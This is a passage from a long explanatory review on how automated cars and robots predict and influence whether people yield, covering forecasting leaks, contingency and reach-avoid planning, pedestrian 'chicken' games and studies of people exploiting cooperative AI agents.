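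*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera et al., 2023), a study from Waymo, gives a simpler case. An automated car is waiting behind another vehicle, and its planner considers driving forward into the space that vehicle occupies. In recorded traffic, cars move forward once the vehicle ahead has moved off. A model given the whole plan can therefore predict that the vehicle ahead will move, and rate the plan as safe. Carrying out the plan would make the car hit the vehicle in front.

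### Testing whether the future leaks into the forecast

What a car does four seconds from now can't affect what another driver does in the next two. Tang and colleagues used this to test Trajectron++, a forecasting model that can take the ego car's future path as an input. They split each six-second ego path from nuScenes, a collection of recorded urban driving, into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of other road users over the first two seconds.

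Their measure was the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It averages the improvement from adding one part of the path to every possible combination of the others. If ν is the accuracy with a given set of parts, the credit for part 3 is

φ₃ = ⅓[ν(3) − ν(none)] + ⅙[ν(1,3) − ν(1)] + ⅙[ν(2,3) − ν(2)] + ⅓[ν(1,2,3) − ν(1,2)].

The researchers filled in each missing part with paths from another model, which had forecast the ego car's movements without knowing the plan. In a model without a leak, the two later parts should receive almost no credit.

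In Trajectron++, the later parts of the path contributed a good deal to the score, which was based on how probable the model had rated what really happened. The first two seconds contributed 0.064, the middle two 0.019 and the last two 0.018. The contributions varied widely from scene to scene, but on average each later part contributed nearly a third as much as the first.

The leak came from a summary of the whole path, which Trajectron++ used before forecasting anything. The model also used the path step by step, which is harmless. Blocking the summary reduced the credit for the later parts of the path to practically zero.

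Passing this test doesn't make a forecast interventional. Seff and colleagues built their model so that each vehicle reacts only to what the others have already done, but they don't claim that it captures cause and effect, because recordings can still omit some causes. If such a model were trained on the invented merges, it would have no advance information that the car was going to merge. But once the car started to move over, the model would treat that as evidence that the other driver had nodded, and its forecast would rise towards 95 per cent.

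### Why accuracy scores favour the riskier model

Researchers usually compare forecasting models by how closely they predict recorded traffic. The drivers in those recordings chose their paths partly by watching everyone else, so each path contains clues about what the others were doing. A model that uses these clues scores better, even though the clues disappear when a planner chooses the path.

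The invented count shows the effect. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened, averaged over all cases. On the 60 recorded merges, a forecast of 95 per cent has a penalty of 0.20 and a forecast of 60 per cent has a penalty of 0.53, so the 95 per cent forecast scores much better. For a car that merges in all 100 encounters, the penalties are 1.23 and 0.67, so the 60 per cent forecast scores better. Researchers who have only the recordings cannot make the second comparison.

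Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this in Trajectron++. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| | No plan given | Whole plan given | Plan given, leak blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance error, best of six forecasts (m) | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Final distance error, best of six forecasts (m) | 4.02 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Penalty based on probability | 1.86 | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The leaky model does clearly better only in the last row, where it improves on the model without a plan by 13.4 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent when the leak is blocked. The distance errors barely differ, perhaps because they are calculated from the best of a forecaster's six guesses, however low a probability it assigned to that guess.

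Seff and colleagues saw the same preference in Waymo's data. Their model's main accuracy score improved by 3.7 per cent when they gave it the other vehicle's path one step at a time, and by 8.2 per cent when they gave it the whole path at once. They concluded that the extra gain came largely from forecasts that would be "nonsensical" as reactions. Tolstaya and colleagues also gave their model a recorded path in full, so the 10 per cent improvement they reported is weak evidence that the model can predict how people would react to a plan.

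Even without a leak, a forecasting model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well a car will drive with it. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several forecasting models to two planners and tested them in 50 simulated scenes in which the ego car and another road user had to interact. With both planners, the most accurate model, Wayformer, led to a lower driving score than MTR-Mini, which was less accurate and had about 40 per cent fewer parameters. The differences were modest for only 50 scenes. The other traffic also replayed its recorded movements whatever the ego car did, so no other road user could yield to it.

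### Drivers are not perfect responders

Planners that predict a driver's response from the driver's goals can also be too confident. The 2016 planner by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues learned people's goals by assuming that they don't always choose the highest-scoring option. On that assumption, if a driver could only yield or carry on, and yielding scored 2 points more, the driver would yield 88 per cent of the time. But when predicting a response, the planner kept only the highest-scoring option, so it would have treated yielding as certain.

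Real drivers also take time to respond. Seff and colleagues cite research showing that unimpaired drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes. Uncertainty can lengthen this delay. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a model of human drivers with simulator data, including cases in which an oncoming vehicle drifts into the driver's lane. People tend to hold off swerving or braking while it is unclear whether that vehicle will turn back, because acting may be premature. A driver who can't tell whether a merging car will come across has the same reason to wait, at the moment when the merging car's planner expects the driver to start braking.

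In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a planner that checks whether people are behaving like best-responders. It starts with an ordinary forecast that gives each nearby driver several possible paths, each with a weight. It then repeatedly multiplies each path's weight by exp(cR). R measures how well the path would serve the driver, given what everyone else is likely to do, and c is the planner's confidence that the driver responds in this way.

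Suppose the cars will collide if the other driver carries on, and that path scores −5. With full confidence in the best-response forecast, one adjustment cuts the path's weight to 0.7 per cent of its original value, so the software practically rules out a driver who doesn't yield. If confidence instead starts at 50 per cent, and the driver's latest movement was four times as likely under the ordinary forecast as under the best-response one, confidence drops to 20 per cent. The same adjustment then leaves the path with 37 per cent of its original weight.

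The planner scored 11 per cent better than earlier planners on a simulated benchmark of highly interactive lane changes. But its confidence in a driver falls only after that driver does something unexpected, and by then a car that has already pulled out may have few options.

### Learning from people who were reacting to people

Most recorded reactions are to human drivers. In each training scene, Tolstaya and colleagues picked one vehicle at random and gave their model that vehicle's future path. The scenes contained about 100 vehicles on average, so the car recording the data would have been picked only about 1 per cent of the time. The model therefore learned almost entirely from people's reactions to ordinary traffic.

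People may respond differently once they know they are facing a machine. In the virtual-reality merging study, some participants who noticed the automated cars' odd behaviour grew more cautious, while others tried to get in front. A model trained on human traffic wouldn't predict either change, but only the attempts to get in front would make it overestimate yielding.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) treats this as part of the wider problem that other drivers can react to a car's plan in ways that a model has not learned. Conformal prediction, the method Prashar adapted, draws a margin around each forecast position wide enough to have covered, say, 80 per cent of past errors. That figure holds only while people behave as they did before. Prashar's software detects drivers whose movements no longer fit the learned behaviour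 and gives them a wider margin. This protects the car from a bad forecast even if nobody knows why the driver changed, but Prashar tested it only in simulation.

### What newer work has improved

Researchers have made most progress on the timing error. For example, *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver model that controls every vehicle in a simulation. To make a conditional forecast, the researchers change what one vehicle does and let the others react step by step, so no simulated driver can react to a manoeuvre before it starts. But the model is still learned from recorded behaviour, so cues missing from the recordings can still bias it.

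*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) addresses the shortage of bad outcomes in the training data of world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see if the car followed a given path. The researchers gave two existing models, Vista and GEM, footage from half a second before 100 real collisions, along with the car's recorded path. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. A new model, which the researchers trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, did so in 86. On collision-free clips from the same accident collection, the new model generated a false collision 8 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM.

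In only some of the collisions they missed did the models predict that another road user would make room. More often, they predicted a different path for the ego car, for instance one where it stopped, or had the two vehicles moving in step so that the gap never closed. The new model's output can't be used directly as a crash probability, because about half of its training samples came from the accident collection, and accidents are far rarer than that on any road.

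In six trials with a real van, the new model's forecasts favoured braking at all 30 decision points after a pedestrian dummy had started to cross, while Vista's favoured it at 30 per cent. This is a large improvement in recognising danger, but a dummy on a cart can't decide to wait, so the trials don't test forecasts of yielding.

Simulated traffic has also become more responsive. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based drivers in a widely used planning benchmark with learned ones that update their behaviour ten times a second. *AutoWorld* (2026) tests learned traffic against a car controlled by a separate planner. Compared with an earlier simulator, it cut the rate of collisions with that car by 70 per cent when the planner was rule-based and by 66 per cent when the planner was learned.

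Simulated drivers may collide less often because they react more like people, or because they yield too readily, as the language model o3 did in the merging task. To tell which, researchers would have to compare how often simulated and real drivers refuse to yield in the same situation.

The problem remains in systems without a separate forecasting step. Many newer systems go straight from sensor data to a driving plan, but they can still form an internal forecast of other vehicles. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), altering that forecast inside a model trained to imitate drivers changed the model's plan in 36 of 59 cases. *CausalVAD* (2026) tries to remove misleading associations inside such systems, using a learned dictionary of typical patterns as a stand-in for the hidden causes. A dictionary built from sensor data may capture the effect of road layout or traffic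 density, but it can't account for a nod that the sensors missed.

Yu's mathematics suggests a different remedy, which is to test actions directly. He constructed a set of two-action problems in which any method that learns only from recordings must choose badly in some cases, whereas a single informative trial of an action is enough to choose well. Real drivers vary, so engineers would need many trials. They could safely vary some actions at random on public roads, such as how early a car indicates, and count how often people make room. Riskier trials, such as pulling out 12 metres ahead of a faster car, would have to take place in a simulator or on a test track, where people know they are in an experiment.

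## How can a machine use likely yielding without depending on it?

While a car still has room to stop, it can creep towards a junction to see whether an oncoming driver slows down. If the driver doesn't, the car loses only a little time.

### The point of no return

Suppose a car is creeping forward at speed v. Its brakes take hold after a delay τ and then slow it by b metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

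d = vτ + v²/2b.

At 5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 4.1 metres to stop, of which it travels 1 metre before the brakes take hold and 3.1 metres while braking. While it is further than that from the conflict zone, it can test whether the other driver yields. Once it is closer, it can't stop in time, so it relies on the other driver to yield unless it can get across before they arrive.

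The test also takes time. If the car starts creeping at 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres from the conflict zone, it reaches the 4.1-metre point after 1.6 seconds. An oncoming driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared will have slowed by only about 1.2 metres per second by then, which is hard to distinguish from simply easing off the accelerator. If the car creeps at 2 metres per second instead, it can stop within 0.9 metres, so it has about 5.5 seconds to watch the other driver. But people may not notice such a small movement, as happened when the Google car crept forward at a four-way stop.

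### Plans that branch

A planner can prepare for both outcomes before it tests whether another driver will give way. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches. A reactive planner carries on as normal until it detects a problem, such as another car turning across its path, and then switches to a fallback such as an emergency stop. A proactive planner works out what to do in either case while the other car's intention is still unclear. The resulting contingency plan branches on what the other driver does and keeps a safe way out until that becomes clear. The branches share their opening moves, because the car can't act on a choice it doesn't yet know. They separate at the branching time, when the other driver's choice is expected to be clear. The plan is safe only if the branching time comes before the point of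 no return.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, built a planner of this kind and tested it on unprotected left turns, where an oncoming driver has priority but may let the car turn first. Many planners choose a single path for the next few seconds, and no single path works well here. If the path must be safe whether or not the driver yields, the car has to wait outside the junction until the driver has passed, so it never tests whether the driver would have yielded. If the planner instead picks the most convenient combination of paths for both cars, it plans as though it controlled both and makes the turn assuming the driver will stop.

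Suppose the driver yields 60 per cent of the time, turning first saves five seconds, and a crash is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. Waiting outside the junction has a value of zero. Turning regardless has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −397 seconds. The car could also enter the junction, watch, and turn only if the driver slows. If having to stop partway loses one second, the expected value is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = +2.6 seconds.

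This assumes that the software never mistakes a driver who is carrying on for one who is yielding. If it makes that mistake with a fraction e of those drivers, the expected payoff falls to 2.6 − 399.6e, which is negative once e exceeds 0.0065, or about one driver in 154. Recognising that a driver has started to yield is easier than predicting it, but the software still has to be right almost every time.

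To compute a branching plan, Rhinehart and colleagues trained a neural network on examples of several cars moving together. At each moment t, the network predicts the next position of each car a as

xₜᵃ = μₜᵃ + σₜᵃzₜᵃ.

Here μ is the car's expected next position given everything that has happened so far, σ is how much that position might vary, and z is a random number, usually close to zero, that determines which possible position results. The software draws every z at random when it forecasts traffic, but when it plans, it chooses the z values for its own car and leaves the other drivers' values random.

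The chosen numbers don't fix a path. Because μ depends on what the other driver has just done, the same numbers produce different movements in different circumstances. With z near zero, for instance, the car does roughly what a typical driver would do next, which might be to turn if the oncoming car has slowed and to wait if it hasn't. The software searches for the numbers that give the highest average of

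log q(x) + log N(x_T; goal) + log δ(x)

over many random versions of the other driver. The first term rewards movements that the network considers likely, the second rewards ending near the destination, and the third penalises breaking any constraint that the engineers have set. The car carries out one step, observes the result and plans again. Each prediction uses only earlier movements, which avoids the timing error found in Trajectron++. The plan can also respond at every step, which means that nobody has to choose a branching time.

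The researchers ran the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, at nine locations not used in training. The table shows the number of runs in which the car reached its destination as quickly as an expert would and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching plan | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Single path for its own car | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
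| Single path for each car, chosen together | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The planner that chose a single path for its own car always arrived, but too slowly to count as a success. The planner that chose paths for both cars had a near-collision every time the other driver didn't yield. The training examples came from hand-written scripts in which the other driver clearly either made room or didn't, whereas real drivers hesitate, and some slow down for reasons unrelated to the planner's car.

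### Estimating how cooperative a driver is

Some planners therefore keep a running probability that the other driver is cooperative, and update it as the driver moves. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1, and each observation is four times as likely to come from a cooperative driver as from an uncooperative one. Each observation then multiplies the odds by four, so after five they are 1,024 to 1, just past the 99.9 per cent threshold in the game of chicken. But this holds only if the observations are independent. Five sensor readings a tenth of a second apart may all come from the same touch of the brakes, and if the driver was braking for a pothole, all five are misleading.

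Zheng and colleagues suggest 0.95 as an example of a probability above which software might treat a driver's intention as settled. That could be enough to justify creeping further, but at that level one driver in 20 would do something else, which is far too many for a car about to pass the point of no return.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, use an even lower threshold for counting on another driver to yield. Their lane-changing software uses the cars' positions and speeds to estimate the probability that the driver behind will yield, and treats yielding as certain when that probability is above 0.85. It completed 497 of 500 simulated lane changes when it predicted the simulated drivers with the same kind of model they followed, but only 437 when it used a different standard model. In 200 scenes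 from recorded traffic, 10 of its planned paths ran into another car's path, although some of those drivers might have braked in reality.

A driver's behaviour can also change partway through an encounter. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, tested a planner that estimates each driver's aggressiveness and attentiveness, then uses these estimates to simulate the results of merging, giving way or changing speed. In a simulated ramp merge, the car pulled in ahead of a normal driver and finished after 11.9 seconds. It let an aggressive driver pass and finished one second later, after 12.9 seconds. In a third run, the other driver behaved normally for three seconds, then turned aggressive and sped up to close the gap. The car abandoned its plan to merge ahead, let the driver pass and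 braked rapidly to a stop near the end of the merging zone.

That was a single demonstration, but Arbabi and colleagues also ran 100 random traffic scenes. With enough planning, their software never broke their limits on how close the car could come to the one behind. A version that assumed every driver was normal broke those limits more often than any other planner they tested, and planning for longer eventually lowered its overall score. The learned driver model was unreliable close to a collision because its training data contained no collisions, so the researchers penalised the car for getting into those situations. Their software was also far too slow for use on the road. In these three runs, each decision took about 30 seconds, with 150 rounds of simulation at about a fifth of a second each.

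Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, compared planners that use the same learned forecasts in different ways. Their own planner considers many paths for the car and several ways other drivers might respond to each. It adds up the probability of a collision across those responses and heavily penalises any path whose total exceeds a set limit. If edging forward would quickly make the other driver's intention clear, the estimated risk falls, so the car does so without a separate instruction to probe.

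In 20 simulated ramp merges, this planner never crashed. Three others that also predicted how drivers would react to the car crashed three to five times each, because their predictions overestimated how cooperative drivers would be. One of these used only the most likely response. At unprotected left turns, the new planner had no crashes and got stuck once in 20 runs. The four planners it was compared with each crashed once or twice and got stuck two to six times. These samples are small, and even a planner that crashes in one merge out of ten on average would have a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 without a crash.

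Arbabi and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant average advantage from probing, or acting to gain information, in their merge. The value of probing probably depends on how the simulated drivers respond to it. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) starts with many guesses about each driver's habits and gives more weight to those that match what the driver does. In the 500 simulated merges and 500 simulated crossroads encounters of *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), people always react predictably to probing. That probably makes probing look more useful than it would be among drivers who ignore or misread it.

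### Influencing people while keeping a fallback

All these planners weigh risk against delay using estimated probabilities, so a bad enough estimate can still take the car past the point where it can safely back out. A stricter rule lets the car follow a plan that assumes others will yield, but only while it also has a safe fallback.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a simple version in which the car starts with a safe plan. At every step, it looks for a hopeful plan that would still leave it a safe fallback at the next step, wherever other road users could have moved by then. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it already had. The car therefore always has a safe plan, provided that it starts with one and the software doesn't underestimate where others could be. In practice, the software uses traffic rules to narrow down where others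 could be, so a driver who breaks those rules, like the one in the speeding Prius in San Francisco, may be somewhere it ruled out.

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents a method called SLIDE (Safely Leveraging Influence in Dynamic Environments). It lets a robot influence a person as much as it can, but only while the robot has a safe fallback against a bounded set of the person's responses.

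SLIDE is based on a reach-avoid game, in which the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision and an imaginary opponent, who stands in for the person, tries to prevent this. Two numbers describe any situation x. The number l(x) is zero or less when the robot has reached its goal, and g(x) is above zero when there is a collision. The value of the situation is

V(x) = max{g(x), min{l(x), min over uᵣ of max over uₕ of V(x⁺)}},

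where uᵣ is the robot's next action, uₕ is the person's, and x⁺ is the situation that follows. In the innermost part, the opponent picks the response that is worst for the robot, and the robot picks the action whose worst response is least bad. The "min" with l(x) means that the robot can succeed either by being at its goal now or by getting there later. The outer "max" makes any collision on the way count as a failure. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach its goal safely whatever the opponent does.

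Suppose a robot arm and a person both want the same mug, and lower values are better. If the robot reaches for the mug, the next situation has a value of −1 if the person switches to something else and +3 if they don't. If the robot waits, the value is −0.5 either way. The robot chooses the action with the better worst case, so it waits. If it could rule out the person still going for the mug, reaching would lead to −1, and the robot would reach.

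SLIDE uses a conditional prediction model to decide what to rule out. For a given robot plan, the model returns several courses, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, that the person might follow over the next second, each with a probability. The software drops any course with a probability below a threshold ε. For each remaining course, it finds the smallest and largest actions among the movements that the model considers reasonably likely. The opponent may then use any action in

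Uₕ(plan) = the union of Uₕ(plan; θᵢ) over every θᵢ with probability of at least ε.

The robot needs a safe response to every human reaction in this set, including unlikely ones. Because the set depends on the robot's plan, the robot can choose a plan that usually makes people move out of its way. In simulation, the set was about 8 wide on average, compared with about 12.5 when the forecast ignored the robot's plan, on a scale where the person's full range of force at each joint was 20. The software also treats its current forecast as part of the situation, so it can allow for learning more about the person as they move.

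Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE only in simulated table-top manipulation. A robot arm and a simulated human arm each reached for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles, and neither knew what the other wanted. If the robot seemed to be reaching for the same type of object as the simulated human, the human switched to the other type.

The researchers compared SLIDE with three baselines. One played the reach-avoid game against a worst-case person who could make any physically possible movement. Another limited the person's movements using forecasts that ignored the robot's plan. The third, an energy-function shield, corrected the robot's movements using a hand-tuned measure of danger. They also ran the robot with no safety control. Each row below covers 1,000 trials of up to 15 seconds.

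| Method | Collisions | Goal reached | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Energy-function shield | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case person | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Forecasts that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE took about a quarter less time than the other two methods based on the reach-avoid game. Its collision rate was slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The shield was a weak baseline because its hand-tuned settings sometimes required more force than the arm could produce.

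The researchers then replaced the simulated person with a stubborn one who never switched objects. SLIDE collided in 1.8 per cent of these trials and took 2.0 seconds on average, almost the same as before. SLIDE had used people's yielding to save time, but it didn't need them to yield to stay safe. In one trial, the robot first tried to make the stubborn person switch to one of the bottles. When the person didn't, the robot backed off and safely took the other bottle. Against a person who always went for whatever the robot seemed to want, collisions doubled to 3.8 per cent.

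Some collisions remained even with the original simulated person. The game was too complex to solve exactly, so a neural network approximated the solution. The protection also applies only if the person stays within the predicted set. A robot arm can give up on one object and take another, while a car near the end of a ramp may only be able to stop. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) applies a related idea to a simulated ramp merge. The other car keeps switching speed, and the ego car repeatedly re-evaluates whether to merge ahead or behind. The ego car takes only actions that keep both cars within a permitted set of positions.

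### Problems with fallbacks

A fallback that involves braking suddenly can surprise the driver behind, and the car then relies on that driver instead of the oncoming one. A car that brakes from 5 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared stops in 3.1 metres. A following driver at the same speed who takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard needs 8.1 metres, and will hit the car in front if the gap was less than 5 metres. The rapid stop in Arbabi and colleagues' third run would have carried the same risk if another car had been close behind on the ramp.

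Braking more gently helps, but the car has to decide earlier. At 2 metres per second squared, the point of no return moves back from 4.1 to 7.3 metres before the conflict zone, while the gap the following driver needs shrinks from 5 metres to 2. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the planner predicts when its own safety system would intervene and avoids those situations, which makes abrupt interventions rarer. Engineers could also require the fallback to be safe for the driver behind, though in dense traffic this might leave no fallback.

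Planning for the worst case can also bring back the freezing robot problem. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) simulated 1,000 encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian who had learned to cause trouble for it. The vehicle completed its task within ten seconds in 37.6 per cent of encounters when its safety filter allowed for anything the pedestrian could do, and in 99.8 per cent when the filter ruled out possibilities as it learned about the pedestrian.

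The second filter was also safer, avoiding collisions and staying on the road in 94.3 per cent of encounters, compared with 77.7 per cent for the worst-case filter. The worst-case filter should have been slower but safer, so the neural network that approximated it probably performed poorly. In Pandya and colleagues' trials, the worst-case robot still reached its goal 97 per cent of the time, so how much caution hinders a robot varies greatly between tasks. Engineers can also set rules, such as minimum safe distances, that limit what a car must prepare for.

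When a machine plans for fewer of the things a person might do, its safety depends heavily on its model of that person. Hu ran another 20,000 encounters with the learning filter, and in 475 of them the person did something outside the predicted range. Of these, 338 (71 per cent) ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (0.5 per cent).

Hu trained a classifier to recognise, at the start of an encounter, whether the predictions were likely to be reliable. It rejected about 5 per cent of starting situations. In 20,000 encounters that it accepted, the number of unsafe outcomes fell from 438 to 107, of which 101 still involved a wrong prediction. When the classifier rejects a situation, the vehicle can use a more conservative filter or hand control to a person. On a road, it would have to do so before the point of no return.

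From these results, Hu calculated with very high confidence that at least 99.2 per cent of accepted encounters would be safe, but this figure applies only to the same simulated opponent. That opponent had learned to hide its intent from the vehicle by moving ambiguously, and Hu expects people who are less aggressive to cause no more failures than it did. Real people may be less hostile and still do things the model never predicts. They may also change their behaviour once they learn the car will back off. Arbabi and colleagues included the driver who turns aggressive because some people might become combative towards automated cars known for putting safety first.

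## How do people act when they expect the machine to yield?

A car that backs off whenever someone refuses to yield protects that person, but it also gives them less reason to yield next time. Someone who is sure the car will stop can walk or pull out in front of it.

### Crosswalk chicken

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, used the game of chicken to predict how self-driving cars that yield to pedestrians would change city streets. Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians today let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted and obeys the law, so people can cross in front of it "with impunity" wherever it has room to brake. This argument overstates how often pedestrians give way today, since 55 per cent of drivers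 stopped at the zebra crossing in the study of Leeds, Athens and Munich.

In the game of chicken, whether a pedestrian gains by stepping out depends on how reliably the car stops. Suppose going first saves the pedestrian five seconds, and being hit is as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worth the risk only if the car fails to stop less than about once in 200,000 times. A machine that fails once in a million times meets that threshold, but a driver who fails once in 10,000 times falls far short of it. Nobody could see that difference by watching traffic, so pedestrians' behavior would depend on what they believe about the cars.

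An automated car's fast reactions also let people step out later. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a "trust zone", in which a pedestrian can no longer get clear in time but the vehicle can still stop. If a car 1.8 metres wide approaches at 10 metres per second, a person walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.3 seconds to cross its path, so anyone who steps out less than 13 metres ahead needs the car to brake. With hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver who takes a second to react needs 17 metres to stop, while an automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs 9. A pedestrian who steps out between 9 and 13 metres ahead can therefore rely on the automated car to stop in time, but not on the driver.

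Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres because pedestrians will count on them to yield. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more of the street to people on foot. This prediction comes from a thought experiment, and it assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* of wanting to step in front of a self-driving car but noticing them "a bit too late". Pedestrians who aren't sure may keep waiting, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out.

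### A car that sometimes refuses

If people can hold up a car that always stops, one remedy is to have the car occasionally not stop. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) worked out how such a car would behave in a model called sequential chicken.

The model divides the paths of the car and the pedestrian into squares that lead to the point where they cross. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Moving slowly loses time, but reaching the crossing point together is much worse for both. Neither can stop completely or steer aside, and they can signal only by changing speed.

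Each turn is a small game of chicken, but its outcomes are new positions rather than final payoffs. If the car is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, the value of their position, v(y, x), is the value of a game with these outcomes:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Car fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

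The software works backwards from the crossing point, where the payoffs are known. For each position it finds a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party could improve on by changing alone. When the two are equally far away, each chooses at random whether to slow, and the probability of slowing rises as they get closer. Once only one slows, the tie is broken and both move fast from then on. But there is always some chance that neither slows in time. Fox and colleagues concluded that if position is the only signal, the best strategies must include some risk of a collision.

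That risk can be tiny. With the figures used above, a pedestrian gains nothing by stepping out if the car refuses to yield about five times in a million. Human drivers already pose this kind of threat unintentionally when they are drunk or not looking. Designing a car to pose it would mean deliberately risking people's lives, which Camara and Fox call unethical and which a court might treat as premeditated.

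They therefore consider milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water at people who block the car, or driving uncomfortably close to them. The car would have to impose a mild penalty much more often than a severe one. If the penalty is as unpleasant as a 10-second delay, and going first saves five seconds, the car would have to impose it in 5/(5 + 10), or one third, of encounters.

The researchers first tested the model on people playing a board game, then used laser sensors to track pairs of people walking towards each other. In the walking trials, only 11 per cent of actions departed from the model's best strategy, but with a collision treated as equivalent to about 3 seconds of delay. Camara and Fox suspect that participants treated the task as a competition in a lab where nothing could go badly wrong. But in virtual reality, people behaved as though avoiding a collision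 was worth almost any delay.

In the later trial with a real vehicle, by Soni and Fox, the best fit was again 3 seconds. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contests, but this is little guide to who would win on a street. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after they lost, which pushed the results towards an even split. The passenger had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person holding the cut-off switch, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

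It is uncertain how well the model describes people in general. Nearly all of Soni and Fox's pedestrians slowed when they were within a metre of the crossing point, whereas the model predicts that about half would. A study in Kalantari's doctoral thesis (2023) concluded that encounters between drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals do not match the Nash equilibrium.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

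Economic games let researchers study how people treat a cooperative machine that can't hurt them. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) reported nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but cooperated with it less, so mistrust can't explain the difference. The researchers called this behaviour algorithm exploitation.

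In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States to see whether this behavior occurs everywhere. Each person played one game, once, for small sums of money. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player choose between giving both of them 70 points and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

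| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI | US, with a person | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice is the clearest test, because that player already knows the first has cooperated and risks nothing by cooperating too. In the United States, 78 per cent of first players trusted the AI to cooperate, but only 34 per cent of second players cooperated after the AI had done so.

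The Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with people, but the difference could be due to chance. The study had only a 23 per cent probability of detecting an effect as small as the one it observed in Japan, so it can't rule out algorithm exploitation there. It does show that the effect was weaker than in the United States, at least in the Trust game.

Guilt may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants who exploited an AI averaged 2.5. But the researchers didn't test whether guilt caused people to cooperate. They suggest that if these results carry over to traffic, robotaxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York.

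People may also leave the effort to a reliable machine without wanting to exploit it. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) simulated groups that risk losing everything unless enough members contribute. Some members were artificial agents with fixed behavior, while the rest copied whoever was doing best. These other members contributed much less when the risk was high and the artificial agents were cooperative, but made up the shortfall when the artificial agents contributed too little.

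### Why fair agents did better than kind ones

These results suggest that a machine might get more cooperation by being less accommodating. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,152 students in China and agents based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Each student played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each time, and the two exchanged messages before choosing.

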